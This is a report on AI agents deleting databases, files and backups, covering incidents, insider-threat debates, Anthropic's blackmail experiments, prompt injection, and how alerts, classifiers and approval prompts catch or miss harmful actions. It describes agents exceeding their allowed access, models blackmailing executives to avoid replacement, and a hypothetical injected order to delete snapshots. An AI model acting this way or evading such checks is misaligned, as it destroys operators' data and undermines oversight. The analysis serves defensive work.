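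The other case began on 28 July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. A developer had connected Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, directly to a personal website's live database. In the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) says the developer had also let the agent run commands and fix problems with the database's structure on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure consistent with a program's code.

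Prisma works out what a database's structure should be by replaying the recorded changes in an empty scratch database, called a shadow database. As Prisma explains on its blog, the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because it is supposed to be disposable. The agent ran a command meant to compare two structures and gave the live database's address as the shadow. Prisma emptied the live database and rebuilt it from an outdated set of changes. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the outdated changes didn't include them.

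No step in this sequence was a request to delete, so a rule that made the agent ask before sending any command containing the word "delete" would not have stopped it. The damage happened through the database's ordinary data-plane connection and left the database itself in place, whereas the PocketOS agent removed the whole volume. Antipov reports that the developer recovered most of the content from backups and data held elsewhere but had to rebuild the site.

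Abdelwahab writes that agents lack a person's instinct to stop after a mistake and tend to keep going. In this case, however, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The report came too late to save the tables, and this is only one case, but it is evidence against a general rule that agents keep going after a mistake.

The original source is a Reddit post by one anonymous user. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the event, but they aren't three firsthand accounts. Prisma treats the case as real, although it has some reason to deny it because its own tool wiped the data. It also has some reason to accept it, because its post about the danger, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), promotes a new version of the tool that no longer uses a shadow database.

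### Agents working with their users' files

Agents that run on a personal computer often have access to the same files as their user and can delete those files without a token.

TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published on 25 September 2026, reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the developer had asked the agent to repair software that analysed stock-options data, which included rebuilding a testing environment. That environment contained Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files.

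The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the code, so badly that the history could not be recovered. Developers often turn to Git first to undo a bad change, but the agent could reach this copy, and the reactions on Reddit suggest that there was no remote one. The evidence is thin because TechRadar relied on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, and SC Media UK relied on TechRadar.

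William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had a milder version of the same experience in November 2026. He asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. He returned to a message from the agent saying that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes and had not restored them. It's unclear which Claude model he was using, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he recovered everything through Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps earlier versions of files.

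Baude posted a screenshot under his own name, so there is better evidence for this small case than for the one with 48,000 files. The case also shows that the task can be as ordinary as changing page numbers, which requires permission to edit documents. On most personal computers, an account that can edit a file can also delete it.

### A television season and a denial

The Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*, a reality competition that the channel TV4 planned to show from 22 November 2026. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware, 15 October) reports that unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server caused the loss. It also reports that TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

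TV4's position changed during the day. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, a Russian news report, says the channel first claimed to know nothing about any AI involvement. Its programme director then denied that an "independently acting" AI agent was responsible, which left open the possibility that a person had used an AI tool. TV4 later ruled out AI altogether. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* adds that Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work.

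Nobody disputes the loss, or that it was permanent because Mastiff's backup system failed, as TV4 says. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again for 2027. But anonymous sources blame an AI agent and a named official denies it, so the case doesn't belong on a list of agent deletions unless better evidence appears. Tom's Hardware nevertheless cited the Swedish season as an earlier example when it covered Baude's lost notes in November, qualifying the claim only with "reportedly" and leaving out TV4's denial.

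### Why the cases give no rate

We can't tell from these cases how often agents destroy data, because the cases became public through posts on X, Reddit or LinkedIn, or through someone talking to a newspaper. Public reports probably miss minor accidents, since an engineer who restores a deleted table in ten minutes has little reason to tell anyone. They probably also miss some serious ones, since a company that loses customer data has good reasons to keep quiet.

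Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells AI security products, so it benefits from a large number, but the bigger problem is that the count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents carried out while able to delete something. Comparing agents with people would also require knowing how many databases engineers delete by mistake during similar work.

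The same gap makes it unsafe to rank the models. Claude was the model in every case described here except the disputed Swedish one, for which no report names a model. That could mean that Claude deletes more data than its competitors, that more developers give it access to live systems, or that stories about it spread more widely. Crane's nine-second deletion became international news within days, and a search for agent accidents now returns dozens of retellings of it.

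## Is an AI agent really an insider?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a valid token that nobody had given it for the task. Writers on AI security disagree about whether to call such an agent an insider. The label matters because a company that thinks of its agents as staff will use staff controls such as vetting and supervision, while one that thinks of them as software will review their permissions.

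Martin and Mercer (2025) argue in *I'm Sorry Dave* that an AI can be an insider. Martin once headed the British government body that advises on protective security, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They define a human insider as someone who "betrays trust" through conduct that could cause harm, and argue that the definition also works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Although "betrays" is an odd word for deleting the wrong disk by mistake, they treat intention as a matter of degree and consider it separately from how much access an insider has, whether an outside party is directing it, and how well it hides what it does. The PocketOS agent had a great deal of access but showed little sign of intent, outside direction or concealment.

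### "Functionally indistinguishable" from human staff

In a June 2026 memorandum, Pistillo and colleagues make the much stronger claim that AI models have privileged access and a growing ability to act against an organisation's wishes, which makes the insider risk "functionally indistinguishable from that posed by their human counterparts". The memorandum is about US national security, where models now work on classified networks, and its recommendations are for the US government. It focuses mainly on leaks, sabotage and theft, and doesn't discuss backups.

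The memorandum classifies things that models have done in experiments as the official guides would if a person had done them. A model that secretly passes information to outsiders would be responsible for a leak. A model that tampers with its employer's systems could be committing what CISA calls "virtual sabotage", which includes deleting code to stop normal operations. This is the closest the memorandum comes to discussing the destruction of backups.

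The claim that an AI agent is an insider holds at the moment of deletion, because a cloud provider that receives a valid token can't tell whether an engineer, a script or an AI agent sent the request.

AI agents and human insiders differ greatly in physical reach and legal accountability. Martin and Mercer point out that AI systems still have a limited ability to act on physical objects, so a backup on an unplugged drive in a cupboard is much safer from an agent than from a dismissed administrator who kept a key. They also note that a person can face legal penalties, while nobody has settled whether an AI system could be accountable in any meaningful sense. An employer can threaten a would-be saboteur with prosecution, but it is hard to see what the equivalent threat to an agent would be.

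The human insiders in the memorandum are also a poor match for the agents that destroyed data in 2026. They include Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who passed secrets to a hostile state, and Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco administrative control over parts of its own network. All of them acted deliberately, while the agents mostly seem to have been trying to finish a task. Pistillo and colleagues do include mistakes in their definition of insider risk, but a reader with Hanssen in mind will prepare for the wrong problem. They also warn that models' behaviour in controlled adversarial tests may not carry over to real use, which is a good reason to doubt the word "indistinguishable".

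### "The hard parts of both"

Another answer is that agents are part insider and part outsider. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda that Gekker, Steratore and colleagues published in July 2026, says that AI systems deployed inside an organisation combine "the hard parts of both" kinds of threat. The group comes from the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and several other organisations.

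An online shop might have thousands of customers, who can each do very little, such as place an order or change an address. Software can enforce those limits without anyone watching. The shop might also have three engineers who can change almost anything, and it relies on them to check one another's work. AI agents could be as numerous as the customers and need as much access as the engineers. Limits as tight as the customers' would stop the agents from doing their jobs, and three engineers couldn't check the work of even several hundred agents.

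For the quoted phrase, Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 blog post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Shlegeris also co-wrote the "field-wide agenda", so its repetition of the argument isn't independent support. At a workshop for the agenda, 14 experts scored possible projects, but they didn't score this claim. Specialists wrote the detailed passages afterwards from their own knowledge and research. The passage appears in a chapter on AI systems that attack the infrastructure hosting them, a topic that ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness and missed the top ten for importance.

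Several authors also have a commercial interest, which they disclose. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and evaluation to AI laboratories and governments, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring agents. According to the disclosure, both companies' markets could grow if people follow the agenda's recommendations. RAND gave the disclosure to the independent reviewers who checked the paper, which is a reasonable safeguard. Still, companies that sell oversight of agents benefit when readers believe older methods are inadequate.

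The argument is sound, but only part of it matters much for backups. One agent deleted PocketOS's database with one request. The danger came from the agent's broad access, and a human engineer with the same token could have deleted the database too. Numbers matter if people have to approve each deletion, because a reviewer with hundreds of requests will start approving them without looking. Gekker and colleagues describe this "rubber-stamping" as a systemic risk.

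### Automation with too many permissions

A sceptic could argue that an agent is a piece of automation rather than an insider, and that if it deletes a database, the fault lies with whoever gave it the power to do so. The dispute between PocketOS and Railway over the scope of a token was largely an argument of this kind.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, come close to this view. They group AI agents with service accounts, API tokens and automated workflows as "machine identities", which they say outnumber human identities in companies by more than 80 to 1. They criticise organisations for spending decades building rules for human accounts without extending them to machines. For example, they blame "a single ungoverned automated agent" for the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, to which they attribute losses of $5.4 billion to $10 billion.

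That "agent" was a security program that crashed Windows computers around the world after a faulty update. The outage is good evidence that automation with wide powers can do enormous harm without any motive, but it says little about AI agents in particular because no language model was involved.

The sceptic's view has a practical advantage, because an organisation can change permissions. PocketOS could have deleted the old token in a minute, but it could not have altered the model.

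But this view leaves out that a script uses only the permissions its code calls for, while an agent may try any it finds. The shop's reporting program could have deleted the orders on any night for two years, but none of its code does that. Suppose the shop replaces the program with an agent and asks it to find out why the report has stopped working. The agent might then try the server's forgotten role or the password in the settings file. At PocketOS, an ordinary script that ran into the credential mismatch would most likely have stopped with an error message. The agent instead searched for another credential and found the stored token, which made the deletion possible.

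Kurtz and Krawiecka accept much of this. They describe an agent as an "active, identity-bearing enterprise actor" that needs controls at least as demanding as those on privileged staff. They also point out that an agent can take a series of individually authorised steps and reach a result that nobody approved.

An AI agent may go beyond the permissions it was granted. In several incidents that AI laboratories disclosed in 2026, agents got into systems that nobody had authorised them to use.

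Whether an agent is an insider doesn't depend on who is to blame for its access, though blaming the person who granted it is often fair. If a shop owner carelessly gives a new clerk the key to the safe and the clerk takes the money, the clerk is still an insider. Fault matters in court or in a dispute with a supplier, but someone designing backups needs to know what the agent might do next.

### An outsider using the agent's access

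In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a program's code, and the agent treats the text as instructions. This works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it is reading as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Martin and Mercer's example is a message telling the system to forget its previous instructions and hand over the salaries of all the senior managers.

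Suppose a shop has an agent that answers customers' complaints and also has access to the shop's cloud account. A stranger sends a complaint that includes an instruction to delete all snapshots before replying. If the agent complies, the stranger has destroyed the shop's snapshots without an account, a password or any contact with the cloud provider.

A stranger who tricks an AI agent into doing damage is an outsider, because the stranger starts without authorised access. The agent has that access and does the damage, like an employee who follows instructions in a forged email from the boss. Security engineers have long called a program tricked into misusing its authority a "confused deputy".

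Writers on AI security disagree about whether "insider" covers this case. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, say that insider risk from agents arises "through autonomy rather than through human intent", and they include an agent that an attacker has compromised and that acts under valid credentials. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reserves the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against human intent because of its training, with no outside adversary. On that definition, the agent that obeyed the stranger's complaint wouldn't count. A company that buys protection against "AI insiders" should therefore ask which of these problems the seller means.

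Prompt injection removes most of the work a ransomware gang has to do. Storm-0501 had to find an administrator account without a second login factor and a computer that the cloud service would accept. The stranger with the complaint needs neither, because the agent has already signed in. Gekker and colleagues add that the agent may be able to choose its next steps without contacting the attacker, in which case a security team would have no suspicious traffic between the two to notice.

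An attacker is still limited by what the agent can reach. Lazer and colleagues describe an experiment on an agent that could run commands on a computer. More than 75% of the malicious commands succeeded when the agent ran without isolation, but almost none did when it ran inside a container, which cuts a program off from the rest of the machine. If the complaints agent had not had access to the cloud account, the stranger's message could not have affected the account.

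### Mistaken, hijacked, or pursuing its own aim

These answers differ partly because they address different failures. Anthropic distinguishes four in an engineering post about a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by its agents. An agent may be overeager and do more than the user wanted. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as one that exists only for testing. It may fall for a prompt injection, or it may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

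For backups, overeager agents and honest mistakes count as one kind of failure, because in both cases the agent is still working on the task its operator set. That leaves three kinds, and the answers to the threat-model questions differ for each.

| | Mistaken agent | Hijacked agent | Agent with its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows about the backups | What it has come across during the task, some of it wrong | The same, plus whatever the attacker tells it | What it has come across or set out to learn |
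| Whether it looks for them | Only if the task involves them | If the attacker's text calls for it | If the backups stand in the way of its aim |
| What it does after a refusal | May try another way to finish the task | May try another way to follow the planted text | May try again, or wait for a better chance |

A mistaken agent often doesn't know that backups are at stake. As far as anyone has reported, the PocketOS agent wasn't looking for the backups it destroyed. A request to reduce the storage bill would be more dangerous, because old backups are large, rarely used and easy to mistake for waste. An agent given that task would look for them, without intending to stop anyone from restoring data.

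Most people would stop when a system refuses their request, but a mistaken agent may not. An engineer who reads "this disk is locked" usually takes it as a sign that somebody wanted to keep the disk. Gekker and colleagues cite research by Irregular in which agents on harmless tasks responded to obstacles by exploiting software flaws and disabling security defences, though nobody had told them to attack anything. Irregular stands to benefit from that finding, but the behaviour resembles the PocketOS agent's search for a token.

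When an action is blocked, an AI agent keeps pursuing its task. If it tries to delete a volume to fix a login problem and the provider refuses, it might find a repair that doesn't touch storage. But if its task is to free up space, the locked backups are the obstacle, and it may look for a way to remove the lock.

A hijacked agent can be much closer to a ransomware intruder. An attacker who wants a ransom has a strong reason to plant an instruction to find and delete the backups. The instruction can be vague, because the agent may already have read the settings that show where the backups are. The attack's persistence depends on both the agent, which can react to a refusal, and the attacker, who can plant more text after seeing the first attempt fail.

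An agent with its own aim has no general reason to destroy backups, but it might do so if they let its operators undo something it had done or contained a record it was trying to hide. A refusal wouldn't remove the aim, so it is safest to assume that the agent would look for another route. It might also stop for a while to avoid notice. The systematic survey calls this kind of failure the agentic insider threat. The survey argues that no test before deployment can detect it, but this follows from its definition, which covers only agents that behave correctly under testing and differently afterwards. The argument doesn't show that testing fails to catch misaligned agents in general.

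### Anthropic's blackmail experiments

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known evidence about agents that act against their operators. Its subtitle describes language models as possible insider threats, and Pistillo and colleagues cite the paper among their examples of blackmail.

The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic and other developers in simulated companies. Each model had a harmless business goal, could read the company's emails, and could send messages without approval. In different versions, the company planned to replace the model with another one, changed its strategy in a way that clashed with the model's goal, or did both. In the main scenario, the emails also revealed that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair.

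Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless the executive cancelled the plan. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs. In another scenario, models passed confidential documents to a competitor. Adding explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

The researchers had designed the scenarios so that blackmail was close to the only way for the model to protect its goal, and the compromising emails were hard to miss. Agents in real offices have many more options, including complaining to someone. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real (55%) than when it wrote that it was a test (6.5%). This suggests the model wasn't simply playing along with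 an obvious test, although a model's statements about its beliefs are weak evidence.

Later models have done better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2025, described much lower rates of this kind of misbehaviour. It also found that the model often recognised artificial scenarios as tests, which may explain some of the improvement. According to the engineering post, Anthropic doesn't currently see misaligned models in practice. That is the company's judgement of its own product, but the public cases of deleted data don't contradict it, because mistakes explain them at least as well as misalignment does.

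The study bears only indirectly on backups. The models had email accounts but no storage to delete, so the results don't show whether a misaligned agent would look for backups. They also don't show what such an agent would do if a system rejected its request, because the researchers told models not to do something but left them able to do it.

### When the reason for a deletion matters

After losing data, the organisation needs to know whether the agent made a mistake or was hijacked. If it made a mistake, the organisation can usually learn a lot from the agent's own messages and commands, as the developer did when Claude Opus 5 reported that it had emptied the live database. The organisation then needs to change what the agent can access. If the agent was hijacked, the organisation also has to find the planted text and work out which other agents have read it. If it restarts the agent without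 removing the text, the agent may be hijacked again.

An agent with its own aim would be the hardest to deal with, because it might have hidden its actions and its account of events couldn't be relied on as evidence. The organisation would also have to worry about every other agent running on the same model, since they may all have the same fault, whereas a dishonest administrator's colleagues don't share his motives.

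How to detect a harmful agent also depends on why it causes harm. A mistaken agent has no reason to hide, and its actions may look like normal work until it deletes the data. A hijacked agent may suddenly do something unrelated to its task, so someone watching for one pattern could easily miss the other.

A storage system that blocks deletion of any copy before a set date checks only the date, so it rejects an early request whether it comes from an overeager agent, a hijacked agent or a dismissed administrator. Anthropic's engineers reach a similar conclusion about their four causes: "In all four cases, the defense is to block the action."

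Anthropic's own defence depends more on the cause of a dangerous action than that sentence suggests. Its classifier has to judge which actions are dangerous, and Anthropic tuned it to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because the company had examples of those from internal testing. A planted instruction that makes a deletion look like routine maintenance might get past the classifier. A rule that refuses every deletion would block that deletion without having to judge whether it was dangerous.

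An agent's intent matters again when a protection can be removed. Storm-0501 encountered locks and immutability policies, and removed some of them. A mistaken agent that gives up after one refusal would leave a removable lock in place, and the lock would appear to have worked. A hijacked agent, or a mistaken one whose task is to free up space, might remove it within seconds. An organisation can't know in advance which of these agents it will have, so it should judge each protection by whether it would stop an agent that keeps trying.

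## Can alerts or human response stop an agent in time?

If nothing blocks a deletion, an organisation may still notice it and step in. Ransomware gangs often leave days to do so, but an agent with working credentials may give no sign until it starts deleting, so the first alert may arrive when the damage is already under way.

### The time limit on undoing a deletion

A deletion is reversible only if this condition holds:

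delay before the deletion becomes final > time to notice + time to respond

Responding means cancelling the deletion, which may take one click. Getting the service running again can take much longer, but that work can wait until the data is safe.

At PocketOS the delay was practically zero, and Crane put the whole deletion at nine seconds. Even if an alert had gone out at once and an engineer had read it, signed in and found the right control within 20 minutes, the deletion would have finished long before. A 10-minute response would also have been far too late. A longer delay can give people time to respond to a deletion this fast, which better monitoring alone can't do.

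Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to its API. This would probably have given PocketOS enough time to respond, because Crane was already dealing with the loss the next morning.

A 48-hour delay would not always be enough. Suppose an agent deletes the online shop's storage at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody watches the systems over the weekend. The delay ends at 18:00 on Sunday, but the engineers do not return until 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours after the deletion. A 72-hour delay would give them until Monday evening, but that would be too short if Monday were a public holiday. The delay therefore has to cover the longest period when nobody is watching, or somebody has to be on call.

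The example also assumes that the engineers notice the loss as soon as they return. They would if the agent had deleted the live database, because the shop's website would have stopped working. But if an agent deletes only the old snapshots to save money, orders keep coming in, and without an alert the staff may not find out until they need to restore something months later. By then, even the longest delay a provider is likely to offer could have expired.

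Alerts can do more when the deletions come in a series. Storm-3168 attempted more than 100 in about seven minutes. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) advises customers to set alerts for unusual spikes in a user's API calls, mainly to catch data theft. A program that suspended the account after the tenth deletion could have saved most of the victim's storage, whereas an engineer responding after 20 minutes would have arrived after the attack had ended. The same program would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which sent only one request. It would also have to distinguish an attack from an agent deleting a thousand temporary files on request.

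### What the usual alerts look for

Ransomware detection relies heavily on signs that somebody is where they shouldn't be. *Proactive Preparation and Hardening Against Destructive Attacks* (McWhirt, Dhake and colleagues, 2026), Mandiant's guide for defenders, recommends searching for repeated failed sign-ins, network scanning, privileged accounts signing in from outside the organisation, and anyone who registers a new second factor within an hour of signing in from an unfamiliar device.

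Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) also includes detection guidance. Daily Security Review's *Storm-0501 Shifts From On-Premises Ransomware to Cloud-Based Extortion* lists signs to hunt for, including unauthorised role assignments, new trusted sign-in sources, and attempts to delete resources in Azure's backup service.

Mandiant's guide has a rule to search for "unauthorized users attempting to access the media and applications" that manage backups. An agent whose job includes managing backups is an authorised user, so the rule would never match it.

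| Signal | Would an agent using its normal account produce it? |
|---|---|
| Failed or unfamiliar sign-in | No. It is already signed in, usually from the same machine as always |
| New device or second factor | No. It has no need to register one |
| Network scanning and other reconnaissance | Usually not, though it may list disks and read settings as part of its work |
| Sudden role assignment | Not if the account already has the power to delete |
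| Unauthorised user reaching the backups | Not if its account, or a credential it found, has access |
| Deletion of backup data | Yes |

These answers apply to an agent acting by mistake. A hijacked agent might scan the network because of instructions in the planted text, and some ordinary tasks can also lead an agent to hand out permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. An alert on new administrator roles should catch that mistake.

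The last row of the table is the most useful. Mandiant's guide covers it too, and advises configuring backup products to raise an alert whenever backup data is deleted or the records that describe it are purged, regardless of who did it.

Another approach is to compare each account's activity with its past activity. If the PocketOS token had only ever managed web domains, its first request to delete a volume would have stood out, but the alert would still have come after the volume was gone. Many systems also receive deletion requests from software at all hours, so an agent's request may not look unusual. Abdelwahab says Railway's API honoured the agent's request as it would have honoured one from a CI pipeline, an automated process that tests and releases code.

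### How many of the alerts would be real?

An alert on deletions will also go off for legitimate ones, and more legitimate deletions mean more false alarms. Suppose one harmful deletion happens each month, and the alert detects 95% of harmful actions but goes off by mistake for 1% of legitimate ones. The table uses these invented numbers to compare an action that happens 2,000 times a month in ordinary work with one that happens five times.

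| Per month (invented numbers) | Common action | Rare action |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate cases | 2,000 | 5 |
| False alarms, at 1% | 20 | 0.05 |
| Harmful cases detected, at 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Share of alerts that are real | about 4.5% | about 95% |

The alert is equally accurate in both columns. For the common action, the team investigates about 21 alerts a month to find one that matters. After a few months, somebody will probably start closing alerts unread. For the rare action, a false alarm comes about once every 20 months.

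Alerts therefore work best on actions that an agent's job never requires. Few agents need to shorten a retention period, remove a lock, switch off a backup schedule or disable logging. Alerts work less well on ordinary deletions, because many agents are supposed to make them. An organisation can also make some routine actions unnecessary, so that alerts on them become more useful. If the shop's old backups expire automatically on day thirty-one, staff and agents have little reason to delete one by hand, so every manual deletion is worth checking.

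An alert on a rare action, such as removing a lock, helps only if it leaves time to respond. An agent can delete a disk a few seconds after removing its lock, so the alert gives a person almost no warning unless the removal takes effect slowly. An alert on rare actions would also have missed the PocketOS deletion, because there was no lock to remove.

Published tests of detectors for AI agents suggest that a 1% false-alarm rate is optimistic. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors on 165 runs of a small model doing airline and retail tasks. At both strict and loose settings, 97% to 99% of the flagged runs had failed. But 144 of the 165 runs were failures, a much higher proportion than a company would accept. The paper also calculates how often flags would be correct at lower failure rates, using a detector that catches 63.2% of failures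 and wrongly flags 10% of good runs. A quarter of its flags would be correct if 5% of runs failed, and only 6% would be if 1% failed.

False-alarm rates also vary widely between detectors. *AgentForesight* (2026) tested whether a model could spot the step at which a group of agents went wrong. A model trained for this task raised false alarms on 2.4% of safe runs, while general-purpose models raised them on 43% to 98%. Even the trained model identified the right step in only about 60% of failed runs.

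Those two studies measured failed tasks rather than harmful actions. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) comes closer by testing a detector for leaks of information an agent should protect. Of the agent's calls to other software that it flagged, 24% were real leaks. The detector was set to flag about 5% of calls, but it flagged at least one call in 59% of episodes, so a company that halted the agent at every flag would halt it in most episodes.

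### Letting software make the decision

A detector that blocks an action before it happens doesn't depend on how quickly people react. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a separate classifier model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then decides whether each risky command may run. The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision.

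The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. It let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With those rates in place of the invented ones, the shop's 2,000 legitimate deletions would produce eight wrong blocks a month, and about 9% of all blocks would be justified. The true share might be lower, because the classifier is probably more likely to block a legitimate deletion than the average legitimate command.

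Wrongly blocking an action is less disruptive than raising a false alarm, however. The system tells the agent why it refused, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task without involving anyone. The system stops the agent and turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

The missed cases are a more serious problem for backups. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. In one example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history. It could likewise treat a request to free up space as consent to delete old snapshots. Anthropic says that overeager behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like "reasonable problem-solving", and that it has found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixes this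 and whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

Outside testers have also attacked the system. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with planted text, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Anthropic models with the classifier on. The classifier explains little of that result, since only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. The planted instructions aimed at outcomes such as data theft, password theft and fraud, so the result is weak evidence about an instruction to delete backups.

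### Asking a person first

An agent can also ask its user to approve a command and wait as long as necessary for the answer, which solves the timing problem. But people who face a long run of requests tend to stop reading them, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic has run the largest experiment on whether people stop coding agents from running dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew was a coding study, but didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

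Fatigue explains only part of that result, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Shorter sessions or more breaks would help less than the fall from 17% to 5% suggests.

Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default, and the testers worked in a test environment with no data of their own to lose. Someone guarding their own customers' records may well read more carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. But its figures from real use are not reassuring, since Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object to some of what Claude proposes.

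Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away, and three said they read requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had set the agent to proceed without asking.

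Neither careful code review nor awareness of security incidents seems to stop developers from approving agent actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. A developer can check every line of code and still not see that a command deleted something along the way. Developers who knew of security incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't, which may be because heavy users of agents both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. The respondents came mostly through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

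An organisation should be wary of treating a record of approvals as evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If a tool stops asking about deletions because its user approved the last 30, it may be relying on approvals the user gave without reading the requests.

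### Showing people what they are approving

Part of the problem is that an approval request usually shows the next command, which may give little indication of its effects. The agent that emptied a website's 22 database tables through Prisma was running a command meant to compare two database structures, and a person asked to approve it could easily have said yes.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better approval requests lead to better decisions. They asked 80 volunteers to decide on 12 requested actions each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a harmless-looking file that it had built from the raw invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of request.

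| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

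More information helped the volunteers, and most of the improvement came from adding facts. The consequence summary's advantage over the log could be due to chance, because each group had only 20 people. Half the requests in the study were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to stay suspicious. Reviewers who see one harmful request among thousands would probably do worse.

At 33 seconds each, careful decisions on the shop's 2,000 monthly deletions would take a reviewer more than 18 hours, and by the study's figures the reviewer would still approve about a quarter of the harmful ones. Five requests to shorten retention or remove a lock would take under three minutes. Approval, like alerting, therefore suits the rare actions, and requiring a second person's consent is most practical for those.

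Another way to learn what a command will do is to run it and check the result. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a common command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, where the project's settings contain different instructions, the same command deletes the source code and its history. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records what changes. A language model then compares the changes with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

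When tasks hid the damage inside an innocent-looking tool, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper, against 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. On a broader set of development tasks, the harm rate was 6.7% with Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% with existing systems.

Caper works because it can undo everything that happens inside the isolated copy. It can't undo a message that has already reached another company's servers, so it switches off outside network access and reports any attempt to connect. It would have stopped the PocketOS agent's request from reaching Railway, and the approving model would have reviewed a command to delete a volume with a certain ID. Neither the command nor the preview would have shown that the ID belonged to the production database, or that deleting the volume would also delete the backups. Only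 Railway's systems had that information. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission requests show whether an action is recoverable, and for a cloud disk that warning would have to come from the provider.

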